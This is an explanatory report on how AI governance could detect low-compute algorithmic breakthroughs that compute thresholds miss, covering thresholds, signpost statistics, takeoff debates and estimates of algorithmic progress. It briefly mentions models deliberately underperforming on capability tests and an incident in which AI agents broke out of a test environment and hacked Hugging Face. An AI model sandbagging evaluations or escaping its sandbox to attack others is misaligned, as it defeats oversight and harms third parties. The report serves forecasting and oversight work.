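# Signposts for detecting algorithmic breakthroughs that compute tracking would miss

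## What compute tracking sees and what it misses

Compute tracking follows progress in artificial intelligence through the computation developers use to train each model, the chips and data centres that carry it out, and the money that pays for them. Governments and forecasters adopted it because the most capable models have mostly been the ones for which developers used the most computation. But a new idea can make a model more capable with no extra computation, and a good enough idea could do so by a wide margin without changing any of these measures. People who worry about such an advance therefore look for other signs of it, or signposts, in test results, published research, the movement of staff and money, and developers' disclosures.

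### Training compute and why regulators count it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer runs data through the model and adjusts the numbers to improve the model's predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Because it is a total rather than a speed, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens it to the distance a car has travelled.

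*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the Nvidia A100, a common training chip, as an example. The chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that rate. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore need about 5,300 A100s for ten weeks, and more in practice because chips seldom reach their rated speed. At 2024 rental prices, and on assumptions that Heim and Koessler describe as optimistic, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 FLOP about $70 million.

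The count is informative because of scaling laws. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes them as power laws, in which a model's loss (the error in its predictions) falls predictably as developers increase the model's size, data and compute. In simplified form, L(C) ≈ a · C^(−b), where L is loss, C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to past runs. Performance on real tasks usually improves as loss falls, but less smoothly. For instance, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely add or multiply, and the skill appeared rather suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

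Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for using training compute in regulation. A developer can calculate it easily from a model's specifications, and can estimate it before training begins because runs that use tens of thousands of chips are planned in advance. Cloud providers can confirm it without seeing the developer's code or data. With a given method, a developer cannot reduce compute without getting a worse model. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Capability tests come closer to measuring what regulators care about, but evaluators can run them only once a model exists, companies can choose tests that make a model look more or less capable, and a model may deliberately underperform.

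Several legislatures have turned the count into a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose model above that threshold counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise, and the developer takes on duties of notification, testing and security. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and California's law, SB 53, uses 10^26 FLOP.

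The number of models a regulator must examine depends heavily on the choice of compute threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and that two exceeded 10^26. By projecting the growth of computing stocks, they forecast 165 and 81 models respectively by the end of 2028 (90% intervals 103 to 306 and 45 to 148). They also considered a moving threshold that includes every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. It captures a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which makes it easier to administer. It would do worse at detecting an advance that needs little compute, because the threshold rises with the largest training run and a small model falls further below it each year.

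Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates only imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They would use a compute threshold only as an initial filter to select models for closer study, and that study would determine what precautions a developer must take. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Sara Hooker, a prominent critic of thresholds, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relation between compute and risk changes so quickly. The disagreement is partly about how fast that relation changes. If it changes slowly, a threshold can remain a useful filter as long as someone keeps adjusting it.

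### What the count leaves out

The largest thing compute tracking misses is better training methods. Developers keep finding model structures, learning rules and training recipes that get more out of each operation, but tracking only counts the operations. The effect is clearest in post-training, the work done on a model after pre-training, its long main training run. Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular uses, typically takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Yet post-training enhancements as a group can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The factor by which compute would have to grow to match an improvement in method is called the improvement's compute-equivalent gain. With a twentyfold gain, a model trained with 5 × 10^24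 FLOP, half the European threshold, would perform like an unenhanced model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the Californian threshold.

Heim and Koessler reply that the ranking of models by compute should still hold, because every developer applies such enhancements and some of them work better on larger models. This argument is weaker for a technique that one company has found and kept to itself than for techniques that everybody has.

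Compute tracking also misses data quality, because an operation counts the same whether the training example is carefully chosen or junk. Specialised biology tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, depend much more on data quality than general-purpose models do, and Heim and Koessler note that such tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute.

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer gain capabilities that came from someone else's compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes distillation as decoupling what a deployed model can do from the original training run. The European rules partly address this by counting compute used for "synthetic data generation" along with pre-training and fine-tuning, but their list does not mention the compute used to train the stronger model. Distillation can also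 be mistaken for an algorithmic breakthrough, because a small model with surprisingly high scores looks much the same from outside whether its developers had a new idea or trained it on a stronger model's outputs.

Models also use computation when they answer, which is known as inference. A developer can raise performance without extra training by letting a model reason at length before replying, or by having it produce many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that the existing thresholds are all "silent on inference". Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that lawmakers wrote their rules just as the major companies were turning to inference-time reasoning, and assumed that better models would come from ever larger pre-training runs. Tracking chips and data centres helps only a little. Kumar and Manning assumed that 60% of AI compute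 in 2025 and 2026 would go to purposes other than training released models, chiefly serving users and running research experiments. Because the chips look alike in each case, tracking them doesn't show whether a company that doubles its stock is planning a bigger model, more customers or more experiments.

Finally, compute tracking would miss a new way of learning that needs little compute, and this gap is the reason to look for signposts. Scaling laws describe how deep learning has behaved so far. Heim and Koessler accept that if another approach replaced it, training compute would become a worse proxy for risk, or stop being one. A small firm or university group with such a method might never come near a compute threshold.

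### How far the count had already drifted by December 2026

Evidence on the size of these omissions is scarce because the leading laboratories keep their training figures secret. Some emerged in early December 2026, during debate over a proposal to lower the American compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that this would burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported his view that leading models used roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stated on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them considerably less.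 These included models that had advanced the state of the art. He said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute, and that much of the recent gain in capability had come from better algorithms.

The word "most" in the statement leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic's very largest models having used more than 10^26. No outside party has checked the figures, and a company benefits from a reputation for efficiency. However, McCandlish was supporting a lower threshold that he expected to burden Anthropic more than most of its rivals. According to backslashN, he also clarified that the figures include post-training, which rules out the simplest explanation for why they are low.

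If he is right, frontier models were falling below California's compute threshold in 2026 without any dramatic discovery. McCandlish said the law's reliance on that threshold had kept it from covering an incident earlier that year, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported only that the state had found that the incident fell short of the law's reporting threshold. A reporting threshold can depend on the harm done as well as the compute used, so the example is weaker than his general point because compute may not be why the incident fell outside the law.

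The disclosure also matters for proposed international agreements. Under some of these proposals, developers could safely publish new algorithms because any cluster of chips large enough to exploit them would be monitored. The less compute a dangerous model needs, the smaller the clusters that inspectors must find.

One response is to track effective compute, which multiplies training compute by the gains from improved methods, so that a more efficient recipe raises the total. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now because it depends on the choice of performance test, cannot be known before training, and cannot be checked without access to details that companies guard. Another option is to track pre-training loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's record of it in November 2026 and proposed common limits based partly on that measure, and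 Anthropic's chief science officer answered with Anthropic's own record. A better pre-training method would show up in such a record even if compute did not change. But the record would miss advances in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss does not depend on that stage.

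### Ordinary progress and breakthroughs

Most of the progress that compute tracking misses is gradual. Algorithmic progress means any improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute, or better performance with the same compute. If g is the compute-equivalent gain of a new method, then L_new(C) = L_old(g · C), which means the new method at compute C does as well as the old one did at g times C. Forecasters usually assume that the combined gain from all new methods grows by a constant factor each year. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate that it doubles every nine months. At that pace, a capability that once required 10^26 FLOP would require 10^25 about two and a half years later. This would make a fixed threshold much less effective, but the change is predictable, so a regulator with the power to adjust the threshold, as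 the European Commission has, can plan for it.

An algorithmic breakthrough is a single new method, or a small set of them, that improves capability far more than a usual year's progress does. If algorithmic efficiency normally doubles every nine months, a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 100 would deliver five years of progress at once. A schedule for lowering the compute threshold would then be five years behind on the day the method came into use. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. Their case for thresholds depends more on that expectation than on any of the practical advantages they list, because nobody would have time to adjust a threshold that failed all at once.

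No agreed number separates a breakthrough from ordinary progress. A reasonable threshold is a gain within months that would ordinarily take several years.

Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, are a borderline case for compute tracking. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. The length of the tasks that models can complete, a second measure, began to grow 40% faster that October. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, so a small set of methods may well have shifted the trend. A forecaster who had kept to the old rate would have badly underestimated progress.

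Even so, the episode counts as ordinary progress, though only barely. By Epoch AI's figures, two years at the new pace brought a little under four years' worth of gains at the old one. The extra gains built up month by month, in public, so observers had time to revise their estimates of the rate of progress. The gains also didn't come entirely from better methods, since a capability index also rises when developers use more compute. If the same extra gains had appeared in one quarter, in one company's models and with no increase in compute, they would have counted as a breakthrough.

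### Signposts and how much they prove

A signpost is an observable event or measurement that is more likely if a breakthrough has happened or is near than otherwise. Its lead time is the time between when someone can first observe it and when the breakthrough has large effects. A false alarm is a signpost that appears although no breakthrough has occurred.

The strength of a signpost as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely the signpost is to appear when there is a breakthrough than when there is none. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the prior odds of a breakthrough by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the signpost.

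posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. A breakthrough has a 2% chance of occurring in a given year, so the prior odds are 2 to 98, or about 0.020. A certain sign appears in 60% of years with a breakthrough and in 10% of years without one, so its likelihood ratio is 6. If the sign appears, the odds are multiplied by 6 to give about 0.122, which is a probability of about 11%.

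Many people are surprised that a sign can catch most breakthroughs, rarely give false alarms, and still be far from conclusive. In 1,000 such years, 20 would have a breakthrough, and the sign would appear in 12 of them. It would also appear in 98 of the 980 years without one. Only 12 of the 110 years with the sign would therefore contain a breakthrough. The sign's absence is modestly informative too, lowering the chance of a breakthrough from 2% to about 0.9%.

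The same arithmetic indicates where effort on a signpost pays off. The table keeps the 2% starting chance and varies the other two numbers.

| Sign appears if there is a breakthrough | Sign appears if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a breakthrough once the sign appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 11% |
| 100% | 10% | 10 | 17% |
| 60% | 2% | 30 | 38% |

If the sign caught every breakthrough, the chance that a breakthrough had occurred when the sign appeared would rise from 11% to 17%, while cutting its false alarms to a fifth would raise that chance to 38%. When the event is rare, a good signpost is mainly one that few other things can set off. An 11% chance may still justify action if the action takes little effort, such as phoning a developer or repeating a test, and missing the event would have serious consequences.

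A signpost can be judged by what it measures, what else could produce it, who sees it first, and how much lead time it leaves. Training compute does well on all four for a conventional scale-up. It measures operations, little besides a large training run produces a large total, the developer and its chip supplier know of the run before it starts, and the lead time is at least as long as the training. It does poorly for a breakthrough that needs little compute, because runs above 10^26 FLOP would continue at much the same rate whether or not the breakthrough had happened. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so observing those runs barely changes the odds that it has.

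## Whether an insight-driven advance would give any warning

How a low-compute breakthrough comes about determines whether anything other than compute would reveal it. Many researchers expect weaker versions to appear in public first, over several years. A minority expect the new method to look like an obscure academic project until it is nearly finished. Steven Byrnes argues in detail in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there would be almost no warning.

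### The argument for almost no warning

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, expects that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind today's leading AI systems, will never reach superintelligence. By superintelligence he means the ability to figure things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all domains. He thinks a different, brain-like learning algorithm will get there, probably in 5 to 25 years. His argument has five main premises.

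1. A fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered can produce general intelligence. The human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, proves that such an algorithm exists.
2. The algorithm needs very little compute. One consumer gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a games computer, might be enough to train a human-level system from scratch.
3. Once the approach does anything impressive, researchers need only about 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. Before that, most observers consider it irrelevant.
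4. This last stretch takes between zero and two years.
5. The developers probably never release the system, and may hardly use it themselves, before it is superintelligent.

Byrnes estimates that training the new system would take less than a thousandth of the compute developers were using for LLMs in 2022. He compares it with GPT-4, which used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new system would need at most 2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is a five-hundredth of the European compute threshold and a five-thousandth of California's. Training might take many months on a single gaming GPU, so he expects researchers to use something like ten Nvidia H100s, data-centre chips that can each perform about 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, 2 × 10^22 operations would take a little over three weeks.

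His argument doesn't depend on AI systems improving themselves. He uses a rough formula that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2014:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort people or machines put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Other forecasters who expect very fast progress mostly think that recalcitrance is high but that AI systems will supply enormous optimisation power. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of this kind, describes millions of person-years of research going into the gap. Byrnes expects fast progress because he thinks recalcitrance will be low, and he puts the effort needed to cross the same gap at 30 person-years at most. This matters for signposts because a huge research effort shows up in chip orders, budgets and hiring, whereas a few people working for a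 year or two do not.

Each premise, if true, would make a different set of signs useless.

| Premise | Signs that would fail |
|---|---|
| A simple algorithm exists outside current methods | Trends in the efficiency of LLMs, since they measure a different technology |
| It needs very little compute | Compute thresholds, chip sales, data-centre construction, fundraising to buy chips |
| 0 to 30 person-years of work remain | Waves of hiring, large research budgets, a long series of improving versions |
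| The last stretch takes 0 to 2 years | Annual surveys, and any sign that leads only to new legislation |
| Developers don't release the system | Product launches, public test scores, reports of incidents among users |

Any warning would mainly come from the early stage. Byrnes expects the crucial work to come from researchers who publish small demonstrations, or toy models, online. He also says an early version might earn money in a niche such as robotics. An observer could see both, but would have to pick them out from many similar projects that lead nowhere.

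The premises also depend on one another. He expects training to be quick partly because it would need little compute. Low compute is also one reason he expects no early release, since developers who don't need to buy many chips are under less pressure to earn revenue. If he is badly wrong about compute, his case for a short and private final stage is weaker too.

### How well the premises hold up

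The evidence for a simple algorithm is biological. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units with broadly similar layers, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from a random state. The genome that encodes the brain is small, and evolution had little time to change it after the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Yet people with this brain design invented science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the savannah.

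Some of Byrnes's readers doubted that the algorithm's simplicity would make progress sudden. One commenter supposed that the brain relies on 20 separate innovations and argued that, because evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, each innovation should make a system somewhat better. Researchers who found them one at a time would then produce a series of improving systems. Another reader replied that although engineers developed the steam engine gradually, someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may get nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Byrnes accepts that partial versions will exist and claims only that they will do nothing impressive that LLMs can't already do better.

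Another objection is based on the similar performance of different neural network designs. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer design, and a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that several rivals, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, match it without substantially exceeding it. He inferred that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another reader replied that the bottleneck might lie in the approach they all share. This seems right, because these designs learn in much the same way, mainly by predicting text, so their parity is weak evidence about a system that learns differently. Byrnes also notes that an influential 2020 study of scaling laws found different curves for transformers and for LSTMs, an older design, so the choice of algorithm can change how well a system performs with a given amount of compute.

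The figure of one gaming GPU is much less certain. Byrnes bases it largely on his views about which computations the brain performs, and he doesn't defend it in the post. One difficulty is that the brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses (the connections between its cells), and storing even one byte for each would take thousands of times a gaming GPU's memory. A simpler program might not need a number for every synapse, but nobody has shown this.

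Compute tracking could miss a breakthrough even if Byrnes is wrong about the gaming GPU. A commenter very roughly estimated the computation in a human lifetime at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost about $200,000 to buy in 2025. That is 15 times Byrnes's figure but only about a thirtieth of the European threshold. A regulator who relied on the threshold would miss a system trained with either amount.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, made the main objection to the compute premise in a comment on the post. He expects the first working version of any new method to be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime, and expects developers to compensate with very large clusters of chips. He argues that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large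 parts of AI research. Some measurements also suggest that many past algorithmic gains depend on scale. If Greenblatt is right, compute tracking would detect the first dangerous system but not later ones that needed less compute.

How much warning there would be depends mainly on whether Byrnes is right that at most 30 person-years of work separate a seemingly irrelevant method from superintelligence. He supports this by contrasting two ways of learning. LLMs acquire abilities quickly by imitating human text, but he thinks existing human knowledge then limits them. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. He thinks most of the work is in getting such a system to the level of a skilled human, and that the same process then carries it further with little extra effort.

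Greenblatt answered that programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. From AlphaGo Zero's training record, he estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes about 30 to 300 times more compute. He also expected developers to combine a new method with imitation, or with LLMs, and so get useful but weaker systems early. Byrnes doubts this would work. He argues that a person who automatically repeated whatever she heard others say would learn less, and he expects a system built partly on imitation to do no better than an LLM. Neither can point to an experiment that settles the question, and the amount of warning depends heavily on the answer.

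A commenter who had worked in a laboratory that modelled the cortex hoped that such systems would learn badly before they learned well, because watching a machine improve itself slowly might make the danger vivid while there was still time to act. Byrnes replied that the stage of learning badly has already lasted for decades, in toy models that few people notice. He also thinks researchers will make the algorithms run efficiently on existing chips during that stage, so optimization wouldn't slow the final stage of development. He therefore thinks the warning exists but looks the same from year to year until very late.

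Greenblatt roughly estimated a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before a better-resourced group builds powerful AI. He counted heavy investment in AI as evidence for slower progress, with a likelihood ratio of about 2 to 1, because people who expected a sudden jump had not predicted that investment. But he gave about a 10% chance to a smaller sudden jump before AI can fully automate AI research. That jump would be worth at least two years of overall AI progress, or perhaps 400 times more effective compute. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, better methods alone would take about six and a half years to give a 400-fold gain. A sudden gain of that size would count as an algorithmic breakthrough even if the rest of Byrnes's scenario were wrong.

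### Whether weaker versions come first

Greenblatt's objections build on an older argument by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that people usually work out how to make a slightly worse version of something before they make the real thing. A slightly worse version of a transformative AI would still be extremely valuable, so somebody would build it and it would change the world first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives Christiano's prediction in economic terms. World output now doubles about every 25 years, and he expects it to double within 4 years before it ever doubles within 1, which would be a hard sign to miss.

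Humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees in a short stretch of evolutionary time, which suggests to some people that intelligence has a "secret sauce". According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, Christiano gives this some weight but argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so a small change could greatly improve that ability. AI companies work directly on making their systems useful, so they would probably have found such a change early.

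Byrnes concedes that technologies with great profit potential rarely advance suddenly because of an idea that people could have had years earlier. He offers a few exceptions, such as wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Suitcases are a poor comparison because they had attracted far less effort than AI has. The chain reaction is a better one because physicists could not have produced it before they understood the nucleus, and AI researchers may lack some comparable understanding.

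He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. It had resisted proof despite a $1 million prize, but he suggested that the proof might be simple. A proof produced with AI settled the question in November 2026. This supports his point that a solution can exist even though many able people have failed to find it. It supports his suggestion about simplicity only if the proof is simple, and it doesn't show that a simple algorithm for intelligence exists.

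The proof counts against Byrnes in another way. He expected LLMs to remain research aids, like search engines and programming tools, and not to find the new method on their own. That expectation looks less safe to the extent that AI supplied the ideas for the proof. If AI can also find better learning algorithms, the companies with the strongest models and the most chips are the most likely to find them first, and governments already watch those companies. But the proof is only limited evidence that AI can do this, because a computer can check a proof line by line, while researchers have to run experiments to judge a new learning algorithm.

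Christiano and Byrnes could both be partly right. A new method might improve steadily for years while remaining worse than LLMs at everything people care about. Few people would pay for it or write about it, and when it overtook LLMs, the best available performance would jump. Some older technologies followed this pattern.

### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last substantially updated in 2020, looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. It measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived:

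size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly progress − years since the last value

If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departs from a well-established trend. Twelve of the 38 trends it studied (32%) had at least one large, robust jump, and ten events caused all of these jumps. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any year.

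These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have changed suddenly (AI Impacts, 2019). *A prior for technological discontinuities* examined a different set of 50 technologies and found 12 with big jumps. If a third of those 12 proved large and robust on closer study, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8%, and even this might be too high, according to the post.

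Several of the ten events had little to do with new ideas. The *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, existed mainly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel wanted to build it. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells to a record height, apparently because Germany wanted to frighten Parisians and accepted poor accuracy. Others depended on new technology or science, and most of these followed something observers could have noticed. The table draws on AI Impacts data and on the case histories of the same events in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020).

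| Event | Jump | What an observer could have noticed earlier |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 years in message speed | Telegraphs already worked on land |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 years in speed of carrying weapons | The speed and range of aircraft had been rising since 1903 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 7,000 years in energy per weight | Physicists had recently discovered fission |
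| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | About 500 years in speed of carrying weapons | Rockets were improving faster than aircraft |
| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | 140 years in temperature | A surprising new kind of superconductor in 1986 |

Grace explains the flight and missile cases by a distance threshold. Aircraft became faster year by year, but their speed didn't count towards the transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were much faster than ships. She thinks someone who compared the trends for rockets and aircraft could have predicted the 1957 jump. The equivalent for AI would be to track how quickly a rival method is improving while it is still worse than LLMs, as well as the best score.

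The superconductors suggest that a result at odds with accepted theory can also be a warning sign. Physicists had thought their theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at roughly that temperature, which was more surprising given the theory than given the trend in record temperatures. A related material passed 90 kelvin the next year, so a specialist who recognised the importance of the first result would have had about a year's warning.

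These signs are much easier to recognise in hindsight. Grace leaves open whether insights cause jumps, but she found that jumps often accompany a lasting change of pace. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. If this holds for AI, a jump would be a reason to expect more fast progress soon afterwards, and so to act quickly.

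Neither of the two AI trends in the study shows a jump of ten years or more. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that helped persuade researchers to adopt deep learning, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend in image recognition. But a gain of several years at once is enough for a breakthrough. Measuring jumps in years also sets a very high bar in a fast-moving field. At the nine-month doubling rate, a ten-year jump is a gain of about 10,000 times, and a hundred-year jump would be about 10^40 times. The historical rates for large jumps are therefore a poor guide to how often AI might see a 100-fold gain.

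### Looking for capabilities that unlock others

Some forecasters assume that capabilities arrive in sequence, with time between them. If so, an observer who knew the sequence could watch for the early capabilities. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a three-step method for identifying these early signs, which it calls canaries after the birds that miners used to detect bad air.

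1. Researchers ask experts from several fields what stands between current AI and some future event, and turn each limitation into a milestone. The questions should stay close to what people know, so a machine-learning researcher describes the limits of the methods she uses, and a psychologist describes the human abilities that machines lack.
2. The experts draw a causal map. An arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first allows progress on the second.
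3. They pick out the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and any bottleneck that blocks the way to an important later one. These are the canaries.

Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method by applying it to AI that matches an average adult on the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. They took their milestones from Cremer's interviews with 25 experts in fields such as computer science and neuroscience, and used the map to identify three canaries.

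- Representations that allow variable-binding and disentanglement. The system separates an input into distinct, abstract parts that it can recombine. The authors thought this underpinned grammar, mathematical reasoning and the formation of concepts.
- Flexible memory. The system stores knowledge, recognises when it applies and reuses it. This would allow continual learning and the revision of old interpretations.
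- Positing unobservables. The system reasons about things it can't see directly, such as number or another person's intentions.

The two authors drew the map alone, without the group of experts that their method calls for, and they describe it as far from definitive. The 25 interviews support the list of milestones but not the arrows between them, and the choice of canaries depends on the arrows. Later events also show that canaries can be hard to interpret. LLMs now write grammatically and prove theorems, abilities that the map placed after variable-binding, but there was no agreed moment when they acquired variable-binding. A usable canary needs a test and a passing score agreed in advance.

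Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their approach assumes a time lag between milestones, and that in some cases a canary could lead to very rapid progress on the next ones. Byrnes expects something close to this. One feature he expects in the new kind of AI is continual learning, which Cremer and Whittlestone thought flexible memory would unlock. By the time a test detected continual learning, the breakthrough might already have happened. He adds that a system that keeps learning is hard to test, because it might fail a task during the test and work out how to do it later.

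The paper suggests a low bar for choosing canaries, because it considers watching too many better than missing an important one. This makes sense if a false alarm takes only some staff time, but less sense if each alarm leads to restrictions on research. The paper also warns that a good map of the capabilities AI lacks could help developers build them.

### Whether people would act on a sign

Even a sign that appears in time may not lead to action. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2017 that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored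 the smoke responded only 10% of the time. In Yudkowsky's view, a fire alarm works mainly by letting everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. The evidence it provides of a fire matters less. He expected the signs of AGI to resemble smoke from under a door, which people can always explain away.

The record since then fits his prediction. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists achievements once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test and driving a car. AI systems have now managed all of them, yet most people never concluded that AGI was about to arrive. This could equally mean that people dismiss good evidence or that the signs were poor. Chess was certainly a poor sign, since computers beat the world champion in 1997 and nothing like AGI followed for decades.

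Yudkowsky's claim is about general agreement, which some useful responses don't require. A government office could decide in advance which test results will lead it to question a developer or repeat an experiment, and then do so whether or not the public is alarmed. Canaries could supply the list of results. Yudkowsky's historical examples suggest that the office should not wait for leading scientists to say that a breakthrough is close. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

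## Estimates of how fast algorithms improve

An office deciding in advance which results should alarm it needs to know how fast algorithms normally improve, because a breakthrough is a departure from that rate. Published estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. A threefold improvement means that developers need a third as much training compute as the year before to reach the same performance.

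### Measuring what compute does not explain

Economists face a similar problem when they measure technological progress. They work out how much an economy's output should have grown given the growth in its labour and capital, and they attribute the rest to productivity. Forecasters do much the same with AI. They estimate how much models should have improved because of extra compute, and count any further improvement as algorithmic progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put algorithmic efficiency in the place that technology has in a standard growth model. The AI residual is a ratio:

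algorithmic progress = compute the old methods would have needed ÷ compute the developer used

Suppose matching a new model with last year's methods would take 60 times last year's compute, but its developer used only 20 times as much. The remaining factor of 3 is algorithmic progress. Because this factor is a residual, it includes any errors in the forecaster's measurements. If the developer used 40 times last year's compute instead of 20, the true factor is only 1.5.

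The compute-equivalent gain is the same ratio for a single method, where C_old(p) and C_new(p) are the training compute that the old and new methods need to reach performance p:

gain at performance p = C_old(p) ÷ C_new(p)

If the old method needs 6 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a given level of performance and the new one needs 2 × 10^24, the gain is a factor of 3. The gain may be different at another level of performance, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function f(C) such that the new method with compute C/f(C) does as well as the old one with compute C.

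### The main estimates

The most widely used figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all measured by how well the model predicts text from Wikipedia or from a standard collection called the Penn Treebank. They then fitted a scaling law with two extra terms for the passage of time. In simplified form:

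L = A ÷ (N · e^(at))^α + B ÷ (D · e^(bt))^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training data and t the time in years. A, B, α and β are constants. The rates a and b describe how quickly better methods make a model behave as if it had more parameters and more data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 ÷ (a + b) years. The estimated halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which most people round to 3.

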